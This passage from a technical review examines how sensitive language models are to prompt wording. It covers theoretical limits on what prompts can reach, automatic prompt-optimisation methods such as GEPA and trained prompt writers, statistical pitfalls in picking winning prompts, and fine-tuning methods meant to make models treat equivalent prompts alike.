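A much larger study links good performance to stability. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, a different team from the 2021 one, took 12,000 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each in ten ways. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the team calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 11 scores and fitted the line

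$$\mu = 93.60 - 1.083\,\sigma$$

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. The team calls this relationship a "scaling law", in which better-performing prompts are also more robust.

A simpler explanation is that a few bad answers lower the mean and raise the standard deviation at the same time. Eleven scores of 90 have a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of zero. If one of them drops to 35, the mean falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 15.8. The 100-point ceiling also leaves little room for variation when the mean is high. Since each mean covers all 11 versions of an instruction, a high mean doesn't show that any one version is well worded, and may only indicate an easy task.

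The method probably also exaggerates the effect of wording. Some of the rewrites added unrelated background or made the request vaguer. The judge saw all 11 answers together, with instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences. The team doesn't report repeating the same prompt, so its standard deviations include sampling noise.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* also tested software that added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. The standard deviation of the judge's scores fell on all six types of task, by 23% to 53%. The mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 on coding but fell from 78.9 to 72.6 on creative writing. In one example, the software changed a request to sort a list into one that named the QuickSort method. Naming the method adds information, so it is not surprising that the answers became more alike. The result fits task inference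 better than familiarity, because a more specific request leaves fewer tasks to choose from, but the team didn't measure perplexity.

### What a prompt can and cannot make a model do

Theorists have also asked which outputs a prompt, however strange, could get from a fixed model. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava et al., 2023) treats this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by choosing its inputs. An output is called reachable if at least one allowed prompt produces it.

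Several results suggest that prompts are very powerful. Petrov and colleagues proved that a suitable transformer with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function if the right vectors precede its input. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) adds that one attention head per layer is enough, and that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to input length. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.) *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

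These existence results offer almost no help with writing prompts. Petrov's theorem concerns soft prompts, which are made of numbers instead of words. The proof in *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that a certain transformer exists, but that transformer is not necessarily like any model a company has trained. Neither result makes the right prompt easy to find or predicts what a slightly different prompt would do.

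Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that even a one-layer network with random, untrained weights can approximate a very broad class of functions, given the right soft prompt. They calculate a separate soft prompt for each function, so the information about the function comes from the prompt rather than from training. Nobody could get useful answers from that network by typing a question, so this kind of theorem implies little about ordinary use.

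Soft prompts also have limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a set of two examples that no soft prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer fit, under certain assumptions about the transformer's weights.

Simple counting gives another limit for prompts made of words. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^L$ prompts of length $L$. There are $2^{2^n}$ ways to assign yes or no to every possible input of $n$ bits. For one fixed model to produce all of them at temperature zero, the prompts must be at least as numerous, so

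$$L \geq \frac{2^n}{\log_2 V}$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary and inputs of only 30 bits, some assignments would need a prompt of about 69 million tokens. This is consistent with *Ask, and it shall be given*, whose theorem puts no fixed limit on the prompt's length.

The task-inference formula implies a more practical limit on prompting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bayesian view to work out which tasks a prompt can reach and which require changes to the model's weights. In the support example, the probability of Billing is a weighted average of 90% and 20%, so a rewording that only changes the balance between those two tasks can never take it above 90% or below 20%. To move it outside that range, a developer would need to add information that introduces a different task, or retrain the model.

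### Which explanations compete

Liu and Chu's account is compatible with the others, because two prompts that produce different answers must produce different calculations somewhere in the model, whatever the reason. If "assign" makes the fault task more likely, that shift must appear in the hidden states. Their analysis can show where two prompts diverge, and it motivates training methods that make the model's internal representations of equivalent prompts more similar, but it doesn't explain why the prompts diverge. That requires another theory.

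Task inference and familiarity are also compatible explanations, since a phrase may be common because people use it for a particular task. But they lead to different predictions when a familiar phrase could apply to several tasks. That phrase should still work well if familiarity matters, but a rarer, more precise phrase should do better if the model is inferring the task. A researcher could test this by varying familiarity and precision separately and running each prompt many times.

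Webson and Pavlick's results conflict more directly with the idea that a model infers its task from the meaning of the instruction. A remark about bonito flakes is irrelevant to whether one sentence follows from another. A defender of task inference might reply that the model could already infer the task from the pair of sentences and the yes-or-no labels. That is plausible, but unless researchers specify the possible tasks and their weights in advance, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

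Templates with equal average scores often succeed on different questions, which may be the most useful evidence for choosing between the theories. Familiarity can't easily explain this, because Gonen and colleagues give each template one perplexity for the whole task. Task inference can explain it, since the question is part of the prompt and affects which task seems likely. Liu and Chu's formula also allows it. Its gradient depends on the question, so the same change of template can raise the probability of a correct answer on one question and lower it on another.

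These theories may need changes for reasoning models. Liu and Chu analyse the probability of a single next token, but a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it answers. In those tokens, it could identify two problems in a message and compare them explicitly, which might make the choice between "sort" and "assign" irrelevant. It could also use one reading in its first sentence and build on it. None of these studies measured which happens more often.

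## Automatic search for prompts, and training against sensitivity

Software can try many prompts and keep the best one, so engineers don't have to guess which wording will work. These searches can raise scores by ten points or more. Much of the gain comes from prompts that add information about the task, get the model to reason for longer, or get it to put its answer where the software looks for it. The alternative is to retrain the model so that wording matters less, which has worked on two very small models but not yet on larger ones.

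### The search loop

Most prompt optimisers, including those in the survey by Ramnath and colleagues, repeat the same loop. A language model proposes prompts, software scores them on examples with known answers, the model proposes more, and the software keeps the best. APE, the Automatic Prompt Engineer (Zhou and colleagues, 2022), searched a set of model-written instructions for the most accurate one. In OPRO (Yang and colleagues, 2023), the model refined its prompts using earlier attempts. Both relied mainly on scores, which don't show why a prompt did badly.

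Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the model more to work with. Their algorithm starts with a pool of one prompt and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on three training examples.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. Show all of this to a language model and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
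4. Run the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score improves, test the prompt on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Always revising the current best prompt can leave a search stuck, with no further improvement. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation example, and drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. Different prompts often succeed on different questions, so one with a mediocre average may still contain a useful instruction.

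### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to favour the better answers among several attempts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051. These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
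| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of a request) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

The starting prompts help explain why GEPA's largest gains came on the two tasks that involve searching for documents. One step of the HotpotQA system began with only "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." A prompt that GEPA wrote for the same step with GPT-4.1 mini adds that the query is for a second search, that the first search used the original question, and that the new query should find the documents still missing. A competent engineer would have included most of this in the starting prompt. GEPA requests such additions by always telling the rewriting model to include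 all "niche and domain specific factual information about the task".

A better description of the task is less likely to help on competition maths, where reinforcement learning scored six points higher. The size of that lead is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, and the team ran each one five times.

Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. By contrast, Sclar and colleagues found that good formats barely transferred between two LLaMA-2 models. Facts about a task should help almost any model, so the transfer is a further sign that GEPA's gains come mostly from information about the task.

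### Lucky winners and narrow lessons

The luck in a winning score, which probably flattered the prompt with the duplicated email, can be estimated. Suppose $K$ prompts are equally good, with true accuracy $p$, and the software scores each on the same $n$ examples. Let $b$ be the share of the variance in right and wrong answers that is due to the prompt, as in Brittlebench, and let $c_K$ be the expected highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best observed score will be about

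$$p + c_K\sqrt{\frac{b\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 prompts that each have a true accuracy of 70%, 100 examples and $b = 0.25$, $c_K$ is 1.87 and the winning prompt will score about 74.3%. The engineer would see a gain of about four points even though no prompt is better than any other. The winner would average 70% on new questions, so the engineer can measure the real gain only by testing on unseen data.

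A search can also produce a prompt that works well only on the kinds of examples used in the search. IFBench's test requests contain kinds of constraint that don't appear in its training or validation requests. With Qwen3 8B, a variant of GEPA that combines parts of different prompts scored 28.2% on the test requests, nearly nine points below the starting prompt, even though the software had chosen the new prompt for its validation score.

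Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found a similar gap with ACE, a method that builds up a list of lessons from past attempts. ACE raised Qwen3 8B's validation score on IFBench by more than 20 points but its test score by only 0.6. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *How to Ask the AI*.)

### Automatic prompts against simple ones

Zhang and colleagues ran GEPA, ACE and a third method, TF-GRPO, on three models of roughly 8 billion parameters and five tasks, with five runs of each. They compared the results with two simple prompts, one that asks the model to solve the problem step by step and one with three worked solutions. The best automatic method did significantly better than the better simple prompt in only 5 of the 15 combinations of model and task. That count favors the automatic methods, because the best of the three was chosen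 using the test scores.

The search itself didn't produce all five wins. The table shows accuracy for GEPA, where "name search" means finding the name between two others in a long list:

| Model and task | Step-by-step prompt | GEPA's starting prompt | GEPA's final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, IFBench | 39.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 |
| Ministral 3, IFBench | 28.5 | 35.9 | 36.7 |
| Ministral 3, name search | 62.0 | 37.4 | 59.6 |
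| Gemma 4, name search | 79.3 | 85.9 | 93.3 |

On IFBench, GEPA's starting template was already well ahead, and the search barely improved the score or made it slightly worse. On Ministral's name search, GEPA gained 22 points but still scored below a one-line request to work step by step. Measuring only the gain over the starting prompt would have made this look like a great success. In the last row, the search did come out ahead.

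Some of the gains came from formatting answers so that the grader could parse them. TF-GRPO raised Gemma's score on competition maths from 67.7% to 73.8%. But when another model extracted the final answer from responses marked wrong, the starting score rose to 91.1% and TF-GRPO's gain fell to 1.5 points. Most of the answers first marked wrong were correct but in the wrong format. One clear sentence in the prompt about the format might fix that with less work than a search.

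The methods helped more when a model's failures were similar. Across the experiments, gains had a correlation of −0.5 with the diversity of the failures. Every question in the name search has the same form, so one lesson can fix many errors, but a mixed set of problems may have no common lesson. In the main comparison, the small models wrote their own prompts. Having a larger model write them sometimes worked much better, but not reliably.

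### A model trained to write prompts

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained the prompt writer itself. Their "advisor", a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, reads ten of another model's attempts, including its reasoning and the correct answers. It then writes one prompt for the whole benchmark. Its reward in training is the other model's accuracy with that prompt on the same ten questions. The model receiving the prompts was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. The table shows its accuracy with prompts from each writer:

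| Benchmark | Baseline prompt | Advisor before training | Trained advisor | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 34.8 | 40.3 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 15.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 5.2 | 22.3 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| JustLogic (not used in training) | 48.4 | 50.0 | 53.0–54.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |

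The small advisor beat both larger models on the first two benchmarks, but it had much more practice. The team trained a separate advisor for each of the first three benchmarks, and each one wrote 12,800 prompts for gpt-oss-20b during training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote a prompt after seeing only ten attempts. JustLogic is a fairer test of general skill because none of the advisors had trained on it, and both larger models did better there. GEPA, which used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the prompts and had thousands of examples to search, reached 65.5%.

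One of the trained advisor's prompts contains almost no facts about the problems. It forbids guessing and tells the model to trace every step, check before answering and assume that every problem is solvable. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which higher reasoning effort raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points or more, because they believe that prompts work mostly by guiding reasoning. The advisor's gains on the first two benchmarks, 16.8 and 12.2 points, are about that size. An engineer might therefore get a similar improvement by raising the effort setting, although a prompt could still be useful where the setting is fixed or higher effort costs too much.

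The advisor's skill transferred unevenly to other models. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the average score of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by 12.3 points. GPT-5 nano gained 1.2 points, while GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 lost between 1.7 and 3.4 points. The paper also reports results for the best of ten prompts for each model, with which GPT-5 nano gained 8.5 points. But the team picked that prompt by its score on the test questions, so part of the gain is probably luck.

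In a second round of revision, the trained advisor and the two larger models revised their own prompts after seeing new attempts, but none gained more than three points on any of the three training benchmarks.

### A search for a worse prompt

The searches described so far could add whatever helped, so they don't show how much wording alone can matter. Agrawal and colleagues came closer by running GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for lowering GPT-5 mini's score on competition maths. It could add trivia but could not contradict the task or remove anything the model needed. The resulting prompt included statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is very long and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%.

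Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder "final answer", copied from the format instruction, where the number should have been, so the model could probably still do the maths. The researchers blame the combination of trivia and a strict format. But the search had also reworded the format instruction, from giving the answer "in exactly the format" shown to formatting it "exactly as" shown, which could be read very literally as an instruction to copy the placeholder. Testing the trivia and the new wording separately would show which caused the failure. Either way, a prompt can contain all the necessary information and still make a capable model's answers useless to the software that reads them.

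### Training on many wordings

A developer who controls a model's weights can instead train it to treat equivalent prompts alike. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on several wordings of each example. A consistency penalty goes further by comparing the model's output probabilities under two wordings, $p_a$ and $p_b$. If $m$ is the average of the two distributions, the penalty is proportional to

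$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_a\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,m)$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical, even if both favour the same wrong answer, so training still needs the usual penalty for errors.

A contrastive objective works on the hidden states. Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the states for two wordings of one example, $s^-$ the similarity between the states for different examples, and $T$ a constant. Training minimises

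$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/T}}{e^{s^+/T}+\sum e^{s^-/T}}$$

which pulls wordings of the same example together and pushes different examples apart.

In a master's thesis submitted in July 2026, Sadrieh compared these methods on four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models trained on 48 datasets and faced 11 new ones in the test. Sadrieh's figure of 54% for the match between template and example comes from two gaps between best and worst templates:

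$$1-\frac{\text{gap in average score over the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap on single examples}}$$

For Model X in the invented table of five questions, the gaps are 60 and 100 points, so the result is 40%. This is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance, so it isn't directly comparable with Brittlebench's figures, though guessing can raise both.

Sadrieh also looked at the gradients, which determine whether training moves each weight up or down. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings of the same examples pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the weights. A weight counts toward that figure even if only one of about five wordings differs from the rest, so there is less conflict than 57% suggests. Overall, the gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.54. Averaging them lost about a fifth of their length, as expected for five gradients of equal length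 with that cosine.

To reduce the conflict, Sadrieh merged the gradients by a kind of vote. One version drops the smallest 20% of each wording's values, then, for each weight, averages only the values whose sign has the larger total. If three wordings give gradient values of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 for a weight, the ordinary average is 0.2 and the merged value is 0.4.

On the two smallest models, merging roughly halved the variance between wordings on examples that the model could solve with at least one template. It lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama 3.2 1B but not on Qwen3 0.6B. The measure slightly overstates the benefit, because it excludes examples that the merged model gets wrong with every template. Merging hardly changed the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates.

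The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and suspects this is why merging failed. Both larger models used LoRA and neither smaller one did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of size. The larger models were already much more consistent, with less than half the variance of the best small ones. None of the four was a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether merging would help the systems most people use.

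Simply shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but didn't reliably make answers more consistent. On the Llama models, the consistency penalty made outputs agree more across wordings on the training tasks, but not on new tasks.

The contrastive results bear on Liu and Chu's suggestion that models are sensitive to wording because equivalent prompts end up far apart inside them. Sadrieh's first version aligned the hidden states at the end of the answer, so a second aligned them at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. On both small models, this made the states for equivalent prompts much more alike than those for different examples. But the answers varied as much as before or slightly more, and Qwen3 0.6B's average score fell by 4.4 points.
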